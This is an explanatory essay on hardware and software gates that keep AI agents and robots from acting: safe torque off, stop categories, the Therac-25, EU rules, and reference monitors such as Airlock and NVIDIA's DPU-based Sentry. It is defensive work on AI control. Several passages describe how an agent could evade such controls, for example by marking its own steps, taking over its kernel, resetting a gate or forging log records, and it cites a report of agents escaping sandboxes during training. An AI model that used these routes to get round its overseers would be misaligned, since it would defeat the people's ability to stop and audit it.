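A software agent may need to go over past work that had effects, and a relay is too crude for this because some of the steps have to run again. Suppose an agent orders stock for a small shop. Yesterday it read the sales figures, calculated what was running low, emailed the supplier an order for 40 crates of lemonade, read the reply and entered the delivery date in the shop's calendar. Overnight, the developer wants to repeat the job with a new rule for calculating the order size. If the agent carries out every step again, the supplier receives a second order.

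The dispatcher, the part of the program that starts each step, can prevent this if someone has marked in advance which steps have no outside effects:

```
to run a step:
    if the mode is "offline" and the step is not marked "no effects":
        if there is a simulated reply, return it
        otherwise, return "blocked"
    otherwise:
        run the step and return its result
```

The dispatcher lets the agent read the sales figures and calculate the order because both steps are marked "no effects", and it blocks the email because that step isn't. It also blocks any step that nobody has marked, which is the safer default.

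Blocking alone would end the test at the email, because the next step needs the supplier's answer. A simulated reply lets the job continue. In the simplest version, the dispatcher returns yesterday's recorded answer, "delivery on Thursday", and the agent goes on to the calendar entry, which the dispatcher also blocks. This works as long as the new order resembles the old one. If the order under the new rule is for 60 crates, yesterday's answer may not apply, because the supplier may have only 50. A language model could write a more suitable answer, but then, as with the Doom controller, the new rule might look good only because of an error in the simulation, such as a supplier with more stock than the real one.

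Suppose the job also saves a copy of the order in a folder. The programmer marked that step "no effects" because it only writes a file. But the supplier's system checks the folder every hour and treats each new file as an order. During the re-run, the dispatcher blocks the email but allows the file to be saved, and 60 crates of lemonade arrive at the shop. The dispatcher followed its rule. The mark may even have been right when the programmer wrote it, if the supplier gained access to the folder later.

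This problem gets worse as the number of steps grows. Suppose a system has 40 steps with outside effects, and each has an independent 1% chance of being marked "no effects" by mistake. The chance that all 40 are marked correctly is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about one such system in three would have at least one step that still acts while the mode is "offline".

The marks also have to come from someone other than the agent. Many language agents write new steps as they work, and an agent that marked its own steps would choose which ones the dispatcher let through. Removing the agent's email account and network connection during the re-run would be more reliable. It would stop both the email and the order in the shared folder, and nobody would need to know what the supplier does with new files.

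## Cutting power to a robot's motors

Preventing a robot's motors from producing torque is the equivalent of taking away a software agent's email account. Factories have long done this to protect people who reach into machines, so suitable parts are easy to buy.

### From the policy to the joint

Suppose the kitchen robot's policy tells the elbow to bend to 40 degrees. A policy like this might send a new target 10 to 50 times a second. The motion controller, a hand-written program, fills in the positions between targets and calculates how much torque the motor should produce, perhaps a thousand times a second. The drive, the electronics that power the motor, makes it produce that torque by switching power transistors on and off thousands of times a second. A gearbox slows the motor's rotation and passes it to the elbow.

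An engineer can interrupt the command at any of these steps:

| Where the cut falls | What has to work | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Between the policy and the motion controller | The software that passes on commands | Another program can command the arm |
| Between the motion controller and the drive | The drive's response to a lost connection | The drive may keep following its last command |
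| Inside the drive, at the transistors | A small circuit in the drive | The arm coasts or sags |
| Between the power supply and the drive | A heavy-duty relay | Charge left in the drive may turn the motor briefly |
| Between the motor and the joint | A brake stronger than the motor | The motor pushes against the brake |

Safe torque off cuts power to a motor at the drive's transistors, so the robot's arm stays still whatever commands the programs upstream send. This takes nearly all of the robot's computer out of the trusted computing base, whereas a cut in software leaves the whole computer in it. A relay in the power supply would have the same effect as safe torque off, but its contacts would wear and the drive's capacitors would have to recharge after every stop. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* presents safe torque off as a replacement for isolating the drive from its supply.

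### How safe torque off works

A typical robot joint has a motor with three wires. For each wire, the drive has one transistor that connects it to the positive side of a DC supply (the high side) and another that connects it to the negative side (the low side). Current enters the motor through a high-side transistor and leaves through a low-side one. The drive keeps changing which transistors conduct so that the magnetic field turns and pulls the rotor round. If the switching stops, the motor can't keep turning, even if the drive still has full supply voltage.

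Each transistor conducts only while a small driver circuit applies a control voltage to it. Safe torque off removes that voltage. In ABB's sequence, opening a switch removes power from the drive's safe-torque-off inputs, the control unit cuts the control voltage to the transistors, and a running motor coasts to a stop. While the switch is open, the drive can't restart, and torque commands from the motion controller have no effect.

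The computer can stay on because it has its own power supply and the cut affects only the last stage of the drive. AutomationDirect's *DURApulse GS30 AC Drive User Manual* gives a response time of 20 milliseconds or less for the cut. In that time, a robot hand moving at one metre per second travels up to 2 centimetres before it begins to coast.

Drives have two channels because a single circuit would fail if one contact stuck in the "on" position. In Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, one channel disconnects the high-side transistors and the other disconnects the low-side ones. The motor can run only while both channels have voltage, because current can't enter it without the high-side transistors or leave it without the low-side ones.

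ABB warns of an exception for permanent-magnet motors, the kind in most robot joints. If a high-side and a low-side transistor on different wires both fail in the conducting state, a steady current can flow without any switching. The rotor then turns to align with the fixed magnetic field and stays there, moving by at most 180 degrees divided by the motor's number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, that is 45 degrees at the motor and less than half a degree at the elbow.

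### How test pulses find faults

Both safe-torque-off inputs carry a voltage whenever the robot is working. If the wire to one input touches another live wire, that input stays on permanently. The arm still moves as usual, so nobody notices the fault until someone needs the stop.

Safety controllers look for such faults by briefly switching each channel off and checking that the signal drops. In a drive design by Texas Instruments (2017), these test pulses last one millisecond, which is too short to affect the motor noticeably. The faults the design can detect include a switch stuck on, an input stuck on and a missing test pulse. After any of these, a monitoring chip turns the transistors off. However, Texas Instruments assumed this chip and left it out of its analysis, so anyone who builds the design has to verify the chip separately.

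This kind of pulse can test only a channel that is on. At night both of the kitchen robot's channels are off, and a fault that turned one back on would make them disagree. According to ABB's *Safe torque off function*, the drive treats a disagreement as a hardware failure and trips. It does the same if an installer uses only one channel to save a wire.

People also have to test the function by hand. In the procedure from ManualsLib's *Safe torque off function*, a chapter of an inverter manual, the tester opens one channel, checks that the motor coasts to a stop, and then gives a start command, which should fail. The tester then repeats these steps with the other channel. Aerotech asks for a manual test between once a year and once a day, depending on the safety rating the machine must meet.

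According to another page of drive instructions on ManualsLib, the function is "ineffective against deliberate sabotage or misuse". The warning presumably concerns people who bridge the wires to keep a machine running. But a robot with a working hand could also damage its own stop circuit, by accident or otherwise, so the wiring should be inside a casing that the arm can't open.

### Stop categories

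IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately and the machine coasts. In a category 1 stop, the drives bring the machine to a controlled stop and then lose power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors keep their power and hold their position.

A category 2 stop is a poor basis for a gate because an arm that holds its position under power needs only a new command to move again. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its actuators after a normal stop. If the actuators need to stay powered for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop.

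A category 1 stop best suits the kitchen robot's evening shutdown. At eleven the timer signals the robot to lower its arm, and thirty seconds later the timer cuts the torque. It must do this even if the robot hasn't reported that it is at rest. If the timer waited for that report, a robot that never sent it would keep its motors on all night, and the agent's outputs would control the gate.

### Gravity and stored energy

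Safe torque off leaves a joint free to turn, so gravity can move it. An arm holding a 2-kilogram pan 70 centimetres from the shoulder needs about 14 newton-metres of torque to support the pan alone (2 × 9.81 × 0.7). Without that torque, the arm falls unless a brake holds it.

Robot makers usually fit brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so cutting the power closes them. The brakes take time to close, and a load that falls freely for a tenth of a second drops about 5 centimetres. The drive should therefore hold the arm until the brake has closed, and only then lose its torque. In an emergency there may be no time for this, and the designer has to accept a small drop.

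The brake also needs to be part of the gate. If the robot's computer can release the brake while the motors are off, the agent can still act by letting the arm fall, which could injure someone. The Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part or held object fall when the power fails. It also requires the maker to prevent stopped parts from drifting or ensure that any drift is harmless.

Other stored energy can also move parts of the robot. A gripper may run on compressed air, and a spring may carry part of the arm's weight and lift the arm when the motor stops producing torque. Safe torque off affects neither. An air-powered gripper needs its own valve controlled by the gate, and the designer has to decide whether a lost signal should release the air or trap it so that the gripper keeps hold of a glass. The Regulation requires makers to provide a safe way for stored energy to dissipate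 after a machine is isolated. It also allows some circuits to stay connected, for example to hold parts or protect information, so leaving a computer on overnight is compatible with the rule.

### Robots that fall without power

ISO's draft standard for balancing robots covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot, is one of them. It weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall can release about 1,100 joules. The heaviest box Digit 5 can lift would have to drop from about five metres to release as much energy.

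Agility's solution is a kind of category 1 stop. When someone comes too close, a separate safety controller can make the robot stop or sit down. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, says the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. The company wants to avoid sudden shutdowns that require a restart.

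Cutting torque to a robot that is already sitting is harmless. But sitting down takes a few seconds, during which the legs need full torque and a working balance controller. If that controller is also a learned network, a safe stop depends on the system that the stop is meant to restrain. A scheduled gate gives the robot time to sit first. If the balance controller malfunctions while the robot is walking, there is no good option, because cutting the torque makes the robot fall and leaving it on lets the robot keep moving.

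### Why releasing a stop should not restart the robot

Suppose that during the night a fault passes one of the network's practice targets, an elbow angle of 120 degrees, to the real motion controller, while the elbow stays at 10 degrees. At seven in the morning, the kitchen timer lifts its block. If torque returns while the controller still has that target, the controller drives the elbow through 110 degrees as fast as its limits allow, perhaps while someone is unloading the dishwasher beside it.

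A good motion controller discards old targets and starts from the joint's measured position, but it does this in software, which a gate should not rely on. Machine designers therefore separate permission to move from the command to start. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". Someone must then deliberately operate a control to restart the machine. ABB's drives also require the user to reset any faults first.

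As an exception, the Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart after a stop without anyone's help if this creates no hazard. A maker who wanted to use this exception for a dishwashing robot would find it hard to show that there is no hazard in a home with small children, and pressing a button in the morning takes little effort.

The reset button should be where a person can see the whole arm but the arm can't reach them. Safety relays commonly reset when the user lets go of the button, so a jammed or taped-down button doesn't reset them. The robot's computer should have no connection to the button. Otherwise the agent could reset the gate with a command, as it can with the run-stop on Hello Robot's Stretch.

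### Limiting commands

A robot needs motor torque to work, so designers put limiters between the policy and the motors. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, documentation for running simulator-trained policies on real robots, lists several. Despite the word "hardware" in the title, its diagram shows the layer as C++ code on the robot's own computer. Only the operator's stop button, which disables torque immediately, works regardless of the robot's state.

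Suppose a robot's elbow may move between 0 and 90 degrees, by at most 2 degrees per command, and receives 50 commands a second. The elbow is at 20 degrees, and the policy outputs a target of 140. A range clamp lowers the target to 90, and a step-size clamp lowers it again to 22. If the policy keeps outputting 140, the elbow reaches 90 degrees after 35 commands, or 0.7 seconds. If the code works, the controller never receives a target beyond 90 degrees or one that moves faster than 100 degrees a second. The arm could still hit a glass in its way, because the clamps don't detect obstacles.

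A watchdog timer checks that new commands arrive at regular intervals. If none arrives in time, the controller holds the last safe target or goes into a safe state. This protects against a crashed program or a loose cable, but not against a faulty policy that keeps sending commands on time. If the robot holds its last target, its motors also still have power. UniLabSim recommends testing these protections before connecting the motors, by injecting an invalid number, requesting an angle outside the range and cutting off the policy mid-run.

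*Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) proposes a stricter limiter, which has not yet been built. A camera feeds a set of small image classifiers, each of which reports one category, such as the type of object in view. A separate programmable chip looks up the combination of categories in a table. Each entry selects one of a fixed set of actuator signals, and any combination without an entry triggers a safe default. On an inspection line, the set might contain "pass", "reject", "flag for a person" and "halt the line". Sudhakar estimates that the whole process would take 11 to 15 milliseconds and that the parts would cost $14 to $30.

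The circuit guarantees that its output is always one of the wired actions, even if the classifiers are corrupted or under attack. Sudhakar assumes that the chip's logic works, that the link to it delivers the categories correctly and that the actuator circuits respond as they should. The assumption about the link looks unnecessary for this guarantee, since the table assigns a wired action to every possible input, including a garbled one. A bad link would only change which wired action the chip output.

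Sudhakar acknowledges that the chosen action may still be wrong, because it depends on the classifiers' output. Repeating an action can also cause harm. One of the paper's examples is a farm device that can irrigate, raise an alert or do nothing. Irrigating once is harmless, but irrigating on every video frame floods the field, even though each action is in the set. The scheme suits devices with a few distinct actions much better than an arm that moves through a continuous range of positions.

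The paper overstates its case against software by claiming that nobody can formally verify software safety constraints. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed a machine-checked proof of its core code in 2009. But an inspector can read a short table much more easily than a proof about a kernel. The circuit could also serve as a gate if it took a mode signal as an extra input and output "no action" for every combination of inputs at night. The agent's computer would then have to be unable to reprogram the chip.

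### Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

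An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the company left many of those checks to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account in 1993, traced two of the accidents to a timing fault. If an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, the machine could end up set partly for one mode and partly for the other. The last accident happened because the software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a certain counter was at zero, and the counter returned to zero each time it passed 255.

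The Therac-20's software had the same timing fault as the Therac-25's, but there the fault blew fuses and the hardware interlocks protected the patients. This comparison is unusually strong evidence for independent hardware, because both machines had the faulty code and only the one without the interlocks injured people.

The Therac-25 made matters worse by letting the operator resume treatment after many kinds of fault by pressing a single key. In one of the accidents involving the timing fault, the operator pressed it after seeing an error message she didn't understand, and the patient received a second overdose.

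The missing interlocks were one of several causes. The company's safety analysis left out software errors, and the company was slow to accept that its machine had injured anyone. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam. The owner of a gated robot might make a similar mistake by replacing a relay with software because the relay has never had to block a dangerous command.

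### Robot standards in late 2026

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition was the first new one since 2011. The first part covers the robot and the second covers the installation around it. The new edition also includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be a separate document. But BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, in a notice proposing a further standard.

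ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap for industrial robots that balance actively. TecnoAndroid reported in September 2026 that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that a vote by 89 member countries would follow. The draft excludes robots outside industrial settings, so it would not cover the kitchen robot even if that robot had legs. In May 2026, the certifier SGS-TÜV Saar said humanoids still lacked harmonised safety standards. It assesses them against general machine and electronic safety standards.

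### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU first published the date as 14 January, a miscalculation it corrected within a week. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, a Cypriot news report of October 2026, still gives the old date, which it took from the national labour inspectorate.

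Under the Regulation, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and they must let people correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and this restriction explicitly covers the learning phase.

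None of this requires a gate for idle hours, since a robot can stay within its movement space and still act overnight. The ban on hazardous changes during learning comes close to the test that training must not change a gate. A maker whose robot updates its weights every night has to show that no update can create a hazard. That seems very hard to show for a neural network alone, and much easier if fixed hardware limits what the network can make the robot do.

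Certification rules also favour safeguards that don't learn. According to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning always needs an independent assessment, but an ordinary logic unit for a safety function doesn't if its maker follows a harmonised standard that covers the relevant requirements. Chen and Nan's collision critic keeps learning while the robot works, so it would need the independent assessment if its maker sold it as a safety component.

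Less clear cases may be common. The testing company Intertek notes in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025) that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". It argues that even a model whose weights stay fixed after sale may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, almost any learned safety filter would need independent assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the broad reading, and regulators may settle on a narrower one.

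The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories, and household appliances that come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. The kitchen robot may well be one of those appliances, in which case its maker would have to satisfy different product-safety rules.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the Machinery Regulation's start date is still January 2027.

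Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components in machinery without equivalent rules for about two years. The objection is partly right. Until 2028, machine makers won't have binding rules on matters such as the quality of training data. But the Machinery Regulation's requirements, including those for self-evolving control systems, will apply for most of that period.

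### Safety systems on humanoids

Some humanoids already have safety certificates. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (September 2026) reported that the German testing organisation had certified the AGIBOT A3 Ultra for electrical, mechanical and functional safety. Functional safety concerns the protective functions that must work when something goes wrong. A functional safety certificate covers particular functions, so a buyer who wants a gate should check whether cutting torque to the joints is one of them.

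Digit 5's safety system is awaiting certification. Agility unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). techAU reports that Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computer, says its inspection laboratory is examining Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body gives final certification.

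NVIDIA says the computer contains a "safety island", a section with its own power, clocks and connections that is physically isolated from the processors running the AI. The island can send a stop signal even if those processors fail. It is a promising place for a gate because an agent on the main processors would have no ordinary way to change the island's program.

The island's inputs matter just as much. NVIDIA describes a warehouse forklift that loads trailers while external cameras watch the area. When a learned vision system detects no workers nearby, the island temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety sensors so that the forklift can work faster, and it restores them when someone enters. A monitor also restores them if a camera fails or the light changes too much. But if the vision system misses a person in good light, the isolated hardware will still carry out the wrong instruction.

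## Checking every action of a software agent from outside

Unlike a robot, whose motors can lose power while its computer stays on, a software agent often computes and acts through the same connection. If the shop's stock agent uses a language model in a provider's data centre, it sends a web request for every step of its reasoning, and it can order lemonade by web request too. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 14.6 new encrypted web connections per task for an agent they tested, most of them calls to the model. Cutting the network would have stopped the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

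Storage causes the same difficulty, because the disk that holds the agent's notes may also hold the folder that the supplier's system checks for new orders. A gate for this agent has to examine each request and let some through.

### Three requirements for a reference monitor

Computer scientists call a mechanism that checks every such request a reference monitor. James Anderson set out its requirements in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must run on every request, the programs it checks must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A relay in a motor's supply meets these requirements easily, because the current has only one route to the motor and the relay contains no software. In software the requirements tend to conflict, because a monitor that covers more kinds of request needs more code, which is harder to verify.

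Many products that check agents' tool calls are vulnerable to tampering. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) argues that the common safety libraries run inside the agent's own process, with the agent's own privileges. The process can skip the check or overwrite its result even if the library has no bugs. Son instead puts the check in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox above the kernel and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

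### Counting the ways out

To find out whether the check runs on every request, someone has to list every way a request can leave. Son wrote a test that does this for Anima OS and found 59 paths:

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls open to ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
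| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no check only read descriptive information or reach no protected resource. The other six need checks because they let a program store and fetch data, read and set saved values, and send and receive messages. Son plans to add these checks later.

The gateway covers 43 of the 49 paths that reach something worth protecting, or 88%. That percentage is a poor measure of safety, because an agent that can send messages by one unchecked path can still act. The six uncovered paths are system calls that a sandboxed agent should not be able to use, so the gap mainly matters for agents that run as ordinary programs or escape their sandbox.

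In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed 123 paths and complete coverage, but withdrew the claim after rebuilding the test. Son deserves credit for the correction, but the original error shows how easily a designer can overestimate coverage. Even a careful count misses any path that isn't on the list. Son also assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and that the compiler behind the sandbox works correctly.

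The weakest point of Anima OS is the size of its kernel. It has about 194,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 8,700 lines of C in the version of seL4 that its developers proved correct, so nobody is likely to verify the Anima kernel completely.

After applying some simple rules, the gateway also uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. On 101 test calls that Son labelled, the full gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it let through 27 of the dangerous calls. The model is therefore valuable during live work, where some calls have to succeed, but a gate that lets through about one dangerous call in five is a poor way to keep an agent from acting at all.

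A gate that refuses every call overnight doesn't need to judge whether any of them is dangerous. Son's gateway has something close to this, a system-wide lockdown that it checks for before anything else. Refusing every call would also be much faster than judging each one, because the language model takes about 358 milliseconds per call, while all the other layers together take about 11 microseconds. A lockdown in the gateway still wouldn't stop the six system calls that never reach it.

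### One order, five designs

Suppose the supplier now takes orders through its website. At midnight, while the developer re-runs yesterday's job, the stock agent tries to submit an order for 60 crates. The gate has to refuse the order but let the agent keep calling its model. The code that has to work for this depends on where the check runs:

| Design | Trusted computing base, besides the processor | If the agent takes over the kernel it runs on |
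|---|---|---|
| Operating-system filters | The host's kernel and the supervisor program | The filters no longer hold |
| Containers | The same, plus the software that sets up the containers | The walls between containers no longer hold |
| Virtual machine, with the supervisor on the host | The hypervisor, the host's operating system, the software that imitates devices, and the supervisor | The agent still has to escape the virtual machine |
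| Supervisor in a separate protected virtual machine | The firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including its kernel | The supervisor still checks file and network requests |
| Network processor outside the host | The card, its firmware and its software | The card still checks the traffic that passes through it |

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, combines the first two designs. NVIDIA presents it as a way to put controls in the agent's environment instead of in the model or the application. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, a small program called the broker starts the agent and confines it with two Linux kernel features. Seccomp catches every attempt to open a network connection, and Landlock limits the files the agent can access. The broker passes each attempt to a supervisor, which checks it against the user's policy. At midnight the policy lists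 only the model's address, so the supervisor refuses the order.

The agent may be able to remove these filters, like any check in its own kernel, if a part of the kernel it can reach has a serious flaw.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network. OpenShell can put the agent and the supervisor in separate containers, with an outer barrier that blocks every network route from the agent except the one to the supervisor. The order for 60 crates then fails even if the agent bypasses the broker. This helps meet the requirement that the check always runs, but it hardly shrinks the trusted computing base, because both containers share the host's kernel.

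A virtual machine has its own kernel. If the agent takes over that kernel, it controls a simulated computer whose network card is a program on the host. Any order the agent sends has to pass through that program, so the host can refuse it. If the supervisor runs inside the agent's virtual machine, as it may for convenience, an agent that takes over the kernel also controls the supervisor.

### Are virtual machines enough?

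Security researchers disagree about whether an ordinary virtual machine can contain an agent skilled at finding software flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues doubt that it can. They cite an August 2026 post in which the security company Trail of Bits states, in the title, that virtual machines won't contain such agents. They also say that agents have already escaped both containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software bugs, and they cite an October 2026 OpenAI report on agents that left several kinds of sandbox during training.

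Virtual machines, however, have a long record of commercial use. Cloud companies rent them out on shared hardware to customers who have no reason to trust one another. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a reference design whose first phase gives each user a separate virtual machine.

Part of the disagreement is about what an escape proves. An escape through a configuration mistake shows that an operator set up the virtual machine badly, which can happen with any of the five designs. An escape through an unknown flaw in the hypervisor is stronger evidence against virtual machines, because the flaw is present even when the operator is careful.

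The disagreement also depends on whether defenders or the agent find the flaws first. Defenders can run a capable model on their own code and repair what it finds before they deploy an agent. But the agent needs only one usable flaw that they failed to find or repair, and an agent that runs every night has many hours to look for it. For the most capable current models, the sceptics probably have the better case against relying on an ordinary virtual machine alone.

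Virtual machines are still useful, because a flaw helps the agent only if it is in code that the agent's requests can reach, and an operator can reduce the amount of that code by removing devices. Airlock itself consists of two virtual machines. Its designers mainly object to how much of the host's software an agent can usually reach from inside a virtual machine.

### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft put the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which the processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory even from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

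When the two machines start, a small layer of firmware compares their policies, which must name each other. It sets up a region of memory that only these two machines can use. It then removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents further sharing. Neither the agent nor the host can change these policies afterwards. The agent's machine then has only two devices for outside communication, one for network connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both.

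The midnight order now goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to open a connection to the supplier's website.
2. The broker in the agent's machine catches the attempt and passes it through the shared memory.
3. The supervisor, in the other machine, checks the address and the type of request against the policy.
4. The address isn't on the list, so the supervisor opens no connection.

An agent that has taken over its own machine's kernel can bypass the broker in step 2, but it gains nothing because the only network route still leads to the supervisor. During the day, when the policy allows the order, the supervisor makes the connection itself and inserts the shop's real password for the supplier's website, so the agent only ever holds a fake one.

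Files go through a similar check. The agent's entire file system belongs to the supervisor's machine, where a policy engine decides on each request to open, create or delete something. It refuses any request from a user that no rule covers. Inside the agent's machine, OpenShell's own file limits apply to everything, including the broker.

#### Attestation and the outside log

The shop's owner can't see which software is running in a data centre, but attestation provides evidence of it. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each virtual machine's initial state, including its kernel. It puts the fingerprint in a token along with a fresh challenge, so nobody can pass off an old token as new. A verifier then compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Airlock's token also lets the verifier check that the shared memory belongs only to these two machines and that the agent's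 machine can't share memory with the host.

This shows only which software started. Software with the right fingerprint may still have a flaw, and an agent may exploit it an hour later.

Airlock keeps a log outside the device. The supervisor's machine records file decisions, network connections and every policy it loads. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. About every two seconds, the machine sends a batch of records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never alters existing ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record reaches the ledger, but file requests don't.

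If an agent took over even the supervisor's machine, it could erase at most the last few seconds of records that had not reached the ledger, but it could write false records from then on. The log sends a signal every ten seconds even when nothing happens. This is useful when an agent should take no external actions all night, because a log with no new entries would otherwise look the same as a broken one.

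#### Tests on a development board

No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested functionality in an emulator and measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board. The board lacks the protective hardware, so they imitated it in software. They acknowledge that the timings are therefore approximate.

A signal's round trip between the two virtual machines took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when it went through the host. Large transfers slowed more, with socket throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. Most file operations were no more than 14% slower, but when a program saved each small write to disk before continuing, the delay rose to two and a half times the baseline.

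The researchers ran the OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks, six times each per configuration. The mean time per task rose 7%, from 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in one virtual machine to 91.4 seconds with Airlock. Time spent on the local system rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but waiting for the model took over 70% of the total in both cases. Some of the difference is chance, because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished slightly faster with Airlock, after fewer steps on average. The outside log added another 3.6 seconds per task.

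An extra ten seconds or so seems a minor delay for a job that runs overnight. But these tests measured only overhead and didn't assess whether the agent's answers were correct. They also didn't test protection, so the argument that the system contains the agent rests on its design and a list of assumptions.

Airlock's guarantees exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, attacks that only stop the system from working, and misuse of services that the policy allows. The design reduces hidden communication channels but doesn't eliminate them. The supervisor's machine contains a full Linux kernel, OpenShell's control programs and the code that serves the two devices, all of which must handle hostile requests correctly. Airlock removes the host from the trusted computing base and narrows what the agent can reach, but the monitor is still too large for anyone to verify completely.

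If the machine running Airlock's supervisor crashes, the agent loses its only route to the network, which leaves its effectors off. This is a good property for a gate, though Airlock's designers don't emphasise it. The agent also loses its disk, however, so an overnight job would stop unless it could finish in memory.

### Moving the check to a network processor

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and software. A server's traffic passes through the card, so a check there doesn't depend on the server's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's supervisor to a DPU in future. They add that the design would have to tie the card's policy to the right agent and leave no path around the card.

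NVIDIA already sells a product that takes this approach, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it presented on 28 September (NVIDIA, 2026). One program, OpenShell, runs beside the agent, and a second, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. In a post of 21 October, NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry controls the agent's only path to its model and works "beyond the agent's reach and knowledge". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) links the launch to NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's view that AI safety calls for better engineering instead of broad restrictions.

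When the midnight order reaches the card, Sentry's gateway examines it before passing anything on. The web request is encrypted, so a simple filter could see the supplier's address but not whether the agent was reading a price list or placing an order. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with the post, the gateway decrypts requests to check them against the rules. Decryption allows finer rules but adds complex software to the trusted computing base.

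The card also has to identify which program sent a request. According to NVIDIA, another component reads parts of the server's memory directly to determine which processes are running and which files they use. NVIDIA says this keeps working if the server's operating system is compromised. The component could plausibly still read the memory, but an agent that controls the operating system also controls much of that memory's contents. Refusing traffic is more dependable because it requires no information from the server.

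The card has to handle all the traffic to meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always runs. In NVIDIA's largest systems, some network cards connect servers to users and others connect graphics processors to each other. NVIDIA claims that a newer arrangement, BlueField Astra, puts the DPU in control of both networks and keeps the server from changing the settings of either. Controlling both matters because guarding the network that connects to users is of limited use if the agent can reach other machines through the one that connects graphics processors.

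Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. This would limit an attack that lasts minutes, but it would not stop the lemonade order if it had already left, because an order fits in a few kilobytes. NVIDIA says the card can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second, a rate at which 100 megabytes pass in a millisecond. For a gate, checking a request before forwarding it, as the card does, matters more than stopping the agent quickly afterwards.

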